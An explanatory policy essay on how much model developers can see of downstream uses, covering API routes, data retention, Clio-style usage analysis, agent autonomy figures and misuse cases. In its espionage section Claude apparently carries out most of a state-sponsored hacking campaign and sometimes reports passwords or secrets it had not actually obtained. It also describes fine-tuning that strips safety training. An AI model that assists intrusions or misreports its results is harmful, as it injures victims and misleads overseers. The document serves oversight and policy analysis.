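# Can a general-purpose model developer know enough about downstream uses to bear safety duties?

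## How a model reaches its users, and who knows what on the way

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. Few companies train such models, because training takes enormous amounts of data, computing power and money. Many more build on them, and most people use a model through a product made by a company other than the model's developer. When such a product causes harm, lawmakers and courts have to decide which company should have tested it, monitored it or switched it off. That is hard because each company knows different things. The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model behaves in tests, but often has little idea what its customers do with it. The product maker knows what the product is for, but usually cannot look inside the model or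 retrain it.

Suppose a software company sells a bank an assistant that reads loan applicants' documents, summarises them and suggests a decision to a loan officer. The software company rents the underlying model, which another company trained. Here, the company that trained the model is the model developer (the "model provider" in EU law), the software company is the integrator, the bank that puts the finished product to use is the deployer, and the loan officer is the user. There may also be a hosting company between developer and integrator, such as a cloud platform, which runs the model on its own computers for customers. One organisation can have more than one role, as when a bank's own programmers write the assistant, making the bank both integrator and deployer. The applicant has none of these roles, despite having the most to lose from a bad suggestion.

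Each time an officer opens an application, the integrator's software sends a request to the model through an API, the interface for sending requests and receiving answers. The request begins with a system prompt, standing instructions that often describe the product. Here it might describe a tool that helps officers at a retail bank assess personal loans. The applicant's payslips and bank statements follow. The model's answer may include a tool call, a single action for the software to carry out, such as fetching a credit report. The integrator may also have fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further on examples such as old loan files to change its behaviour.

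Anyone able to read these requests would learn a good deal about the use, but not whether the officer followed the suggestion or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Five routes

How much of this the developer learns depends on how the model reaches its users. The most direct route is the developer's own app, where an officer can paste an application into a chatbot with no integrator in between. Anthropic, for one, retains what users type and what the model answers on its consumer apps. But without an integrator's system prompt, the developer has to guess the officer's purpose from what the officer writes.

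With direct API access, every request, including the system prompt, runs on the developer's servers. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) write in *The value chain of general-purpose AI* that this lets the developer set conditions for access, log requests, look for patterns of misuse and cut customers off. But the developer does not necessarily keep the text. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not retain API conversations by default, though it does for its most capable models.

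Some customers buy API access with zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not store their requests and answers. The text still passes through the developer's systems, where automated filters can check it. But the developer can't go back and compare many requests with one another, and some misuse becomes visible only that way. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this as the reason for restricting the term on its strongest models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the bank Wells Fargo helped shape an arrangement in which the records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

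A hosting company can prevent a developer from seeing how its model is used. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and under its *Data retention* terms it does not share customers' prompts and outputs with the developers of those models. AWS looks for abuse itself and, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, may ask a customer about its use and suspend its access. Anthropic can therefore require human review of the traffic as a condition of access to its strongest models without ever seeing that traffic. The company that owns the platform does not always run the model, though. Microsoft sells access to Claude through its own platform, but Anthropic operates the model and processes the data there.

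The last route is open weights, which are model files that the developer publishes so that anyone can download, run and change them. Küspert and colleagues call this a one-off interaction. The developer uploads the files, the integrator downloads them, and the loan assistant can then run for years without any request reaching the developer.

### What each company can know

The more a developer can see of how its model is used, the less the integrator can often learn about the model itself. With open weights, the integrator can examine the model's parameters and test it as much as its own computers allow, while the developer sees none of the use. Through a direct API, the developer can see the requests, but the integrator has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs. Zero data retention and hosting companies are exceptions that make matters worse, because they reduce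 what the developer can see without letting the integrator learn more about the model.

Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that a developer may have full knowledge of how its model functions but too little information to grasp the risks of the finished product, while the deployer can observe the product in use but has no inside knowledge of the model. "Full knowledge" overstates what the developer has, because, as Küspert and colleagues point out, the computations inside these models are hard to explain and the models can develop abilities their makers never intended. The developer's advantage is that it can inspect the model and retrain it if it finds a problem.

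*Artificial Intelligence Act*, a policy brief for the Mozilla Foundation (Gahntz and Pershan, 2022), gives an example. Company A uses company B's model, through an API, to summarise writing samples from job applicants, and fine-tunes it on samples from earlier applicants. A cannot describe B's training data or the model's design, both of which may be trade secrets. B probably does not know what A is doing, so it cannot test the summaries for accuracy or work out how a human should supervise them. B also has no access to A's fine-tuning data. The bank's assistant is the same case, with loan files instead of writing samples.

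A developer may, however, require customers to upload their fine-tuning data to its own server, as Küspert and colleagues note. The developer then holds the file, whether or not any of its staff have opened it or the contract lets them. It may also hold a stored system prompt that begins by describing a loan assistant. The developer lacks actual knowledge of that use until a person or a program reads the prompt, but finding out would take very little effort. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge from constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a party because it ought to have found out. A related idea is foreseeable use, which is use that a reasonable developer should have expected, whether or not it did.

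So how hard it is to find something out matters as much as what anyone already knows. In the loan case, the developer can easily ask customers at sign-up what they are building, though they can easily lie. Software can sort stored system prompts by subject. Learning whether the assistant treats applicants fairly is harder, because the developer would need the bank's decisions, which are confidential and full of personal data. With open weights, the developer may be unable to get a full picture however much it spends. The integrator can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the suggestions. But it pays for every request, and Engler and Renda argue that pricing by volume discourages the extensive, routine testing that a risky use needs. Anyone with an API key can send hostile prompts, so their doubt that an outside company can do much red teaming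 (attacking a model to find its faults) through an API seems too strong. Removing parts of a model to see what they do, which is also on their list, does require the model's files.

Engler and Renda suggest a test, borrowed from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that places the duty on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can most effectively identify a risk and act to reduce it. They note that this is really two tests, and different companies may pass them. The bank is best placed to notice that the assistant marks down applicants from one district, but if the cause lies in the model, only the developer can retrain it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, concludes that deployers need information from further up the chain and a way to report problems back up to whoever can fix them. Such reports would be among the easiest information for a developer to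 get.

### Kinds of duty

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists many different possible safety duties, some for developers and some for companies that modify a model. The table sorts the main ones by what a developer would need to know.

| Duty | In the loan case | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Checking for dangerous abilities and common errors; checking loan summaries for accuracy and bias | For general checks, the model; for the loan checks, also the task, the applicants and the officer's part in the decision |
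| Documenting it | Describing its training, its limits and the uses it has passed tests for | The model, and roughly what integrators need to be told |
| Vetting customers | Asking who the integrator is and what it plans to build | The customer's identity and stated purpose |
| Monitoring | Looking for forbidden or dangerous use in requests and answers | The traffic, with enough context to tell good use from bad |
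| Warning | Telling integrators about a newly found fault | The fault, and how to reach the people affected |
| Withdrawing access | Cutting off a customer that breaks the rules | Which account is at fault, and on what evidence |

A developer can meet some safety duties without knowing how its model is used. It can document the model without having heard of a bank that uses it, and it needs little more than a mailing list to send out a warning. Withdrawal takes control as well as knowledge. The developer of an open-weights model may read in the newspaper about an unsafe loan assistant built on it and have no way to stop it. Monitoring may push developers to store conversations for long periods, and Williams and colleagues worry about the surveillance that would follow.

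Lack of context causes the most trouble in testing. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, separate "upstream" safety, which concerns what a model can do, from "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a particular setting. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it has to limit its force when it touches frail people, while in a factory the main safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to disable it before they approach. Car makers have tried to analyse components without tying them to a particular vehicle, and the York researchers, one of whom advised on such a project, found this difficult even for an electric motor. The motor might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model can be used in far more arrangements than a motor.

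### Three positions on who should bear the duties

In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Alex Engler (2022), then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argues that safety duties should depend on how a model is used. He says a developer can improve its model in general but cannot guarantee that it will be effective and unbiased in an application the developer does not know about. The same language model might search legal documents, write advertising copy, grade essays or detect abusive comments. Good engineering cannot settle whether a given application should exist. Rules on the model itself would also cover trivial uses, such as an image generator adapted to recommend clothes.

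Engler would let the integrator bear the whole responsibility only once it has the model files. A developer that wanted to sell into hiring, medicine, education or financial services would have to transfer them, along with documentation of the data and the training. The loan assistant's maker could then test the model inside the finished product as often as it liked. Without the transfer, the integrator would be responsible for a model it cannot examine, which Engler does not defend.

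Two months earlier, Engler and Andrea Renda had asked for less. They recommended that the EU's AI Act, then in draft, discourage but not ban API access for high-risk uses, meaning those for which the draft set strict rules. The law could warn integrators that building a high-risk product on an API exposes them to duties they may be unable to meet. It could also require developers to collaborate with integrators, including after the product is on the market, or encourage developers to sell the model itself with thorough documentation.

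Moving the model has drawbacks, as the five routes show. A developer that hands over its files can no longer see the requests, and it loses most chances to monitor use or withdraw access. Engler concedes that the proposal would probably make malicious use mildly worse, and suggests other remedies for that, such as content moderation on platforms. A company that receives the files may also be unable to use them. Küspert and colleagues observe that computing power is so expensive and scarce that some companies cannot even load a large model, and a small maker of loan software could well be one of them.

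In 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, was working on rules for general-purpose models that would exempt any developer that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions. Gahntz and Pershan objected that developers could avoid safety duties by adding a sentence to their instructions. In the loan case, the developer would add "not for credit decisions" to its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its model, and keep serving anyone who sent requests. The burden would fall on smaller companies, and risks that need to be dealt with during the model's design might go unaddressed.

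Engler and Renda had read an earlier version of the draft as somewhat stricter than that. On their reading, a developer would lose the exemption if it had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system, and would have to act if it discovered "statistically significant trends" of misuse. A developer that keeps no records will discover no trends, so such a rule could reward a company for releasing its model through the channels where it sees least of how the model is used. The Mozilla brief proposes dividing the duties. Developers would manage risks in the model's design as fully as they can, and the company that adapts the model would be responsible for testing under real conditions and human oversight.

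Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, also favour dividing duties, and they are more willing to place them directly on some integrators. They are concerned about companies that modify a model. Fine-tuning can strip out a model's safety training at low cost, and in one experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened that training by accident. The developer cannot foresee every such change. If the law binds only the developer, a regulator may have no direct way to stop an integrator that makes a dangerous one.

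Even so, Williams and colleagues would start with the developer, which should have to consider how others might modify its model and put safeguards in place where feasible. Integrators would at first get voluntary guidance. Direct duties "may" be warranted later for those that knowingly and significantly weaken a regulated model's safeguards, or have other reasons to believe that their changes created an unacceptable risk. These companies would have to register with an authority and show that they had the risk under control. Williams and colleagues are cautious partly because so many organisations can modify models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers do this, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. They also found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from a modified model.

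The loan assistant fits this scheme badly. Williams and colleagues exclude companies that use an unmodified model for a specific purpose, but they count added tools and some kinds of prompting as modifications, so an assistant that fetches credit reports could be either included or excluded. They also focus mainly on other kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An assistant that turned down creditworthy people might never meet their test for direct duties, and the bank's applicants would have to rely on other rules for protection, such as those the EU has since adopted for high-risk uses.

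## What one developer learned from a million agent actions

Outside its own apps, a developer can best see how people use its model when they access it directly through its API. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives an idea of how much a developer can see this way. The company examined almost a million tool calls from thousands of API customers to study agents, which it defines as AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The bank's loan assistant is an agent in this sense because it can fetch a credit report.

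### What a request contains

If the loan assistant runs on Claude, each request to Anthropic includes the system prompt, the applicant's documents, and everything the software and Claude have exchanged so far. It also includes tool definitions, which list the actions Claude may request and the inputs each one needs. One tool might fetch a credit report, and another might save a suggestion in the bank's records. A key in the request identifies the paying account. That account belongs to the software company, so Anthropic may learn the bank's name only if the system prompt or a document mentions it.

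Claude cannot fetch the credit report itself, so it answers with a tool call that names the tool and gives the applicant's details. The integrator's software runs the tool, then sends Claude a second request that repeats the whole history and adds the credit report at the end. Claude writes its summary and makes another tool call to save a suggestion that the bank decline the loan.

Anthropic may see nothing after that, even if a credit committee reviews every refusal the next morning. The request also doesn't show whether the applicant exists, because a programmer testing the assistant on invented applicants sends requests that look just like real ones.

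Many products are harder to follow than this one. To save money, an integrator might split the job into three requests. The first extracts the income from the payslips, the second condenses the credit report, and the last uses only a few figures to produce a suggestion. Someone who read only the last request might not realise that it concerned a loan.

### How long developers keep the text

A developer can later study only the text it has kept. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the company doesn't retain ordinary API traffic by default, but according to its commercial policy, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, which implies that it may store them until then. The 30-day limit is probably the better guide, because the documentation refers customers to the commercial policy for the standard terms. If Anthropic's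 automated safety classifiers flag a conversation as breaking the usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged text. Zero data retention also does not cover every feature. If the software company sent a day's loan applications as a single batch job, Anthropic would store them for 29 days, even if the contract provided for zero retention of the company's other traffic.

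Since June 2026, Anthropic has required data from its strongest models, which now include Claude Fable 5.2, to be kept for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Each request on its own may look like an ordinary failed attempt. Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that the automated systems have flagged, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

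Anthropic has since relaxed the rule for some customers. Eligible companies can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications until Anthropic can store the records in the customer's own cloud. A bank that wrote its own loan assistant might qualify, but a software company that sells one to banks would need separate terms with Anthropic.

OpenAI keeps logs of API customers' content and uses them to look for abuse, but eligible customers can have their content excluded or get zero data retention. Customers who choose either option are responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. The contract thus shifts a safety duty to the integrator when the developer stops logging the content it would check for abuse.

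In August 2026 OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Its existing safety systems check each request from zero-retention customers separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that would look for patterns across related requests. The text would stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. OpenAI would receive an alert with a category and a severity, but no text. Such an alert might reveal a cyberattack, but OpenAI would learn nothing about a loan assistant that worked as intended and treated applicants badly.

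Software still has to decrypt and read the text somewhere. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company had explained how its new system would do this. The same article shows that insisting on keeping records can drive users away. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 under the 30-day rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps private, refused to run its verified tests. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that it could lose business if its rivals had no such rule.

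### How Clio turns conversations into counts

Even when a developer has the text, its staff cannot read millions of conversations, and customers would not want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to get around both problems by having Claude read the conversations. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights.

A researcher writes a set of questions, such as what task the user is working on. Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample, with instructions to leave out private details. For the loan assistant, the task might be "summarising an applicant's bank statements and suggesting a loan decision". Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions.

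To group open-ended answers, software first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts answers with similar embeddings into clusters. Claude reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short description for it. Claude also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a broad category, such as financial services, and narrow it down to personal loans.

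Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. Claude then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. The analyst sees titles, descriptions and numbers, but not the conversations.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. The tool assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The team estimated that running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Agents' histories can be far longer than chats, so reading them would cost more, but a developer that already holds the text could hardly claim that finding out roughly what its customers do is too expensive.

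The tool doesn't show which customer does what, because Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a specific organisation, such as a business with 15 employees. A safety team might badly want to know which company makes the loan assistant, but the tool removes that information. If only two or three customers make such products, the tool may drop the cluster entirely. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to keep, so lending decisions could end up with invoices and tax returns under a vague heading about financial documents.

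These are choices about privacy more than limits of the technology. Anthropic has also used Clio for enforcement, in one case finding and banning a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. But the 2024 research excluded business customers, including all API users, while the study of agents included API users.

### Counting the actions

For that study, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude examined each call with its context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and judged what kind of work the call belonged to, whether a human seemed to be involved, whether the agent seemed to have safeguards, and whether anyone could undo the action. It also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that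 it could do substantial harm.

Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Finance, customer service, sales and several other fields each accounted for a few percent at most. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

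These are shares of actions, and the shares of products could be very different. A coding agent might make 200 calls to read and edit files in one task, while the loan assistant makes two per application, so one coding task would count as much in the sample as 100 loan applications. Anthropic acknowledges that the method gives extra weight to products that make many calls in a row. The small figure for finance therefore doesn't show that few people depend on financial products built with Claude.

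Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could. Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes wrongly judged that one was, for instance when software had passed on a user's message for moderation. The 73% is therefore an upper limit, and at least a quarter of the calls probably ran without anyone involved. In a note, Anthropic also calls the 80% an upper limit on "direct human oversight", although in the main text that figure covers any kind of safeguard.

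Even a correct classification would reveal little about how closely the human was paying attention. If the loan assistant's system prompt specified that an officer makes the final decision, Claude would have good reason to count a human as involved, whether the officer read the whole file or clicked "accept" after three seconds.

Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler or hunting for unknown security flaws. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

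A developer can learn more about what to test from the individual clusters. In one, agents retrieved patients' medical records at users' request, with an average risk score of 4.4. In another, they moved containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories (4.8). The riskiest cluster Anthropic lists involved planting back doors to steal API keys, and it scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk.

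Anthropic uses the scores to compare actions and does not claim that they are precise. A deeper problem with using them to judge a product like the loan assistant is that each score covers a single call, so it can't capture harm that appears only across many calls. Fetching one credit report is harmless, and an officer can reverse one saved suggestion. But if the assistant marks down applicants from one district, the harm lies in the pattern across thousands of applications.

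### What the API did not show

Anthropic could not reliably link separate API requests into a session, the series of steps an agent takes to finish a job. It therefore had to judge each tool call without knowing what the agent did next. It also could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered had taken place. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests of whether an agent can be made to misbehave, but it could not separate these from real use.

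An agent that looks fully autonomous in the API traffic may also belong to a product where people check everything before it takes effect, as the bank's credit committee does. Such hidden review, along with test traffic, makes the agents look more dangerous than they are, while Claude's tendency to report human involvement where there is none makes them look safer. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

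A developer that can see every step an agent takes may still need context to judge whether the agent failed. In a letter to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that had no access to the personnel system but worked out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and job offers in shared storage. It had permission to read every document it used. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the company wanted, which may not be in the request. Similarly, the loan assistant might infer an applicant's illness from pharmacy payments in a bank statement, and Anthropic would see only an agent reading a file its user had given it.

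A developer can see far more of how its model is used when it also makes the product. Anthropic can follow a session in Claude Code, its own coding agent, from beginning to end. It found that the median turn, the time between Claude starting and stopping work, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

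Anthropic could also see how people supervised the agent. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct a mistake. On the API, Anthropic could not even measure how long someone had been using an agent. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people to learn whether those without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

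Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because experienced users seem to stop approving each one and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. But the evidence comes from programming, where users can test the agent's work by running the code. Anthropic concedes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. A loan officer, for example, can't test whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

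The loan assistant's maker can see how its product is used, as Anthropic can with Claude Code. It can link the requests for one loan application, because its own software sent them. It can record how long each officer looked at a suggestion and how often officers overruled one. If the bank agrees, it can also compare suggestions with repayments. The integrator can therefore collect most of what Anthropic could not see as ordinary product data.

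### Studies that leave out other companies' products

Few studies of AI use look at the products that integrators build. Anthropic (2026) reported in August on a pilot that let three outside groups use its usage data to answer their own questions. The groups were a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai or Claude Code. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations in its sample, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People did this most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money.

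A finding like that should interest anyone who worries about loan decisions, but it cannot show how the bank's assistant works. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. The sample could therefore have included a loan officer pasting an application into a personal Claude account, but not the same officer's use of the bank's assistant.

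The appendix also warns that Clio's clusters can be misleading if the question behind them forces Claude to find something in every conversation, because Claude will find it even when it isn't there. Asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Similarly, if asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a problem in all of them unless it has the option of answering that nothing did.

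Cluster titles can exaggerate too. Anthropic's instructions to Claude slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, to avoid missing real harm. As a result, ordinary help with a legal question may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories rather than cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is.

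The agent study partly meets this standard, because Claude could answer "not inferable" when the context was too thin. But the 94% accuracy in the original Clio paper applies to topics, and Anthropic warns that the paper did not validate questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's feelings. It is also much harder to judge whether a human is really supervising an agent than whether a conversation is about cooking, as the overcounting of humans shows.

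Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations behind the clusters. The outside researchers had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats with more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the question was badly worded.

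Better privacy may make rare uses still harder to see. Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published clusters. They identified no one, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. That would protect small customers, but also hide more of the unusual products that a safety team might want to know about.

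OpenAI's large usage study covered only the consumer versions of ChatGPT, leaving out the Teams, Enterprise and Education plans (Fortune, 2025). More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work, which suggests that consumer data would poorly represent products that companies build for their staff. Anthropic's agent study cites Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that productivity and learning tasks were the most common in usage data from Perplexity, an AI search company.

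| Study | What it covers | Products built by integrators |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, 2024 | One million conversations on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai | No |
| OpenAI's usage study, 2025 | Free, Plus and Pro plans of ChatGPT | No |
| Anthropic's agent study, February 2026 | 998,481 API tool calls, plus sessions in Claude Code | Yes, but only as isolated tool calls |
| Anthropic's study of coding expertise, 2026 | About 400,000 sessions in Claude Code | No |
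| The pilot for outside researchers, August 2026 | About 250,000 conversations per group on Claude.ai or Claude Code, from Free, Pro and Max users | No |

Outsiders have little chance of checking any of this. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher who helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations with AI. Reuel complains that no independent source can corroborate the companies' reports. The pilot is an improvement because Anthropic could not veto unwelcome findings, but Anthropic still drew the samples and ran the tool.

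### Which duties this knowledge could support

The case for a duty to test is strongest where a use appears in the developer's own data. Anthropic knows that some customers have agents that retrieve medical records, even if it does not know which hospitals, if any, use them. It can test whether Claude mixes up patients with similar names or reveals a record to the wrong person, and tell integrators what it found. If lending formed a large enough cluster, Anthropic could also test Claude on invented loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The integrator and the bank would still be responsible for testing the finished assistant with the bank's own rules and applicants.

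It would also be reasonable to expect a developer that stores API traffic to analyze it this way from time to time. The computing is cheap at the prices Tamkin and colleagues give. The larger expense is lost business, because some customers will leave if the developer stores their text. As with the draft EU rule on misuse trends, a duty limited to developers with records would give developers a reason to keep none, so lawmakers would have to decide how much traffic a developer may choose not to see.

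The case for making the developer check human oversight is weak. Anthropic's figures rest on a model's guesses from single tool calls, and those guesses tend to overstate human involvement. The integrator can measure how officers respond to suggestions, and the bank can decide how much time they get. Anthropic could reasonably require both companies to record this as a condition of access, but it would have to rely on them for the numbers.

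Vetting customers falls somewhere in between. A program could compare each account's system prompts with the purpose the customer gave at sign-up, and flag a supposed writing aid that had begun to assess loans. The research version of Clio cannot do this because it removes the customer's identity. Anthropic would need a separate process for reviewing individual accounts, and business customers would probably object to that more than they do to anonymous counts.

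A cluster is not enough evidence to withdraw a customer's access. Anthropic passes signs of misuse from Clio to its safety team, but a cluster's title may be exaggerated, and the accounts behind it may have little in common. A customer whose agent appears to steal passwords may be a criminal or a bank testing its own defences. Anthropic would have to examine the account or ask the customer before cutting off access.

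## An espionage campaign that the developer detected

In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers and steal information. This group differed from the company that makes the loan assistant, which has every reason to fix a fault once someone points it out. The main source on the case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

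Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out how far it went. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought that appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks had succeeded.

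The group used Claude Code, connected mostly to ordinary security-testing software. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did most of the work between approvals. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in through it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

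### What the traffic showed

The group exposed itself by keeping the attack up for so long. At the attack's peak, it sent thousands of requests at several operations per second, faster than any person could type or read. The accounts also sent Claude far more data than they got back as text. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. A developer can measure the pace and volume of traffic without reading the requests, but it has to read them to learn who the targets are.

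Anthropic concluded from these patterns that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That figure is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic concedes that it could see only how the group used Claude. If the attackers also planned on paper or worked with other software, that work would not appear in the traffic.

The effects on victims were also hard to see. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or described public information as a secret discovery, so Anthropic could not rely on its reports of success. The handful of confirmed break-ins is therefore a minimum. There were signs that the group later handed its access to other teams, and Anthropic does not describe what those teams did with it.

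Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran unnoticed. It also does not say whether the group broke into anything during the ten days of investigation. Both facts would matter to a court deciding whether the company should have known earlier or acted faster.

### One view of thirty targets

Each victim could see only its own network. A chemical manufacturer might have noticed a strange login and blocked it without learning that a foreign ministry had the same intruder. Many of the requests to the model would have looked harmless one at a time, because security firms send similar ones when they test a client's defences. Anthropic, however, could see requests aimed at some 30 unrelated organisations.

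Anthropic does not explain how it connected the accounts in this case, but its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives some idea of how such links work. The company traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one Claude account because the sites shared infrastructure. It found one man in Bangladesh rotating through 29 accounts to mass-produce fake news. It also tied nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who checked any of those eight on its own would have found nothing wrong.

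In the loan case, lawmakers can require the integrator to test and monitor its product, because the integrator wants the product to work and has a business to lose. The spies were the integrator, deployer and user, and they intended the harm. A law requiring them to test their attack software or report misuse would have protected nobody. The victims had no contract with Anthropic and probably did not know that Claude was involved. Anthropic was the only party in the chain that could both notice the campaign and cut off access to the model.

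The developer could also warn people who had never been its customers. A developer can warn the target of a break-in only if it finds the target's name in the attacker's requests, so it must have kept those requests or read them as they came in.

### The threat reports of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains 43 cases, counting each AI company accused of copying Claude as a separate case.

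| Kind of misuse | Cases | How Anthropic found them |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 10 | Mostly unstated |
| Covert influence, such as networks of fake accounts | 9 | Seven through its own work, two through outside tips |
| Training rival models on Claude's answers | 7 | Account data and purpose-built classifiers, described only in general terms |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | Its own detection and investigations |
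| Hacking | 5 | Mostly unstated |
| Biology | 5 | A blocked request in one case, mostly unstated in the others |
| Fraud | 1 | Unstated |

One of the two tips came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The other came from OpenAI, which had seen a banned user return to its own platform, and led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Anthropic credits none of the 43 cases to a tip from the police or another authority.

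Anthropic rarely gives both the date an operation began and the date of the ban, so the delay usually has to be inferred. The drone team began work in mid-May 2026, and the report covers nothing later than August, so the team was active for at most three and a half months before the ban. The network of 70 news sites was already publishing near-identical articles on 11 September 2025. If the report's dates are right, Anthropic cannot have shut down the account before December, so the network operated for at least 11 weeks. Someone attacking European political parties continued for a month using stolen API keys. In two weeks of April 2026, a group of dating apps used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 different people in conversations with at least 25,000 users.

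In other cases Anthropic acted before much harm was done. For example, it banned a company whose tool for profiling Iranian social media users was still in the pilot stage. A social media site usually notices an influence operation only once the posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see the operators writing their plans. But once the posts are live, Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies to learn what became of them.

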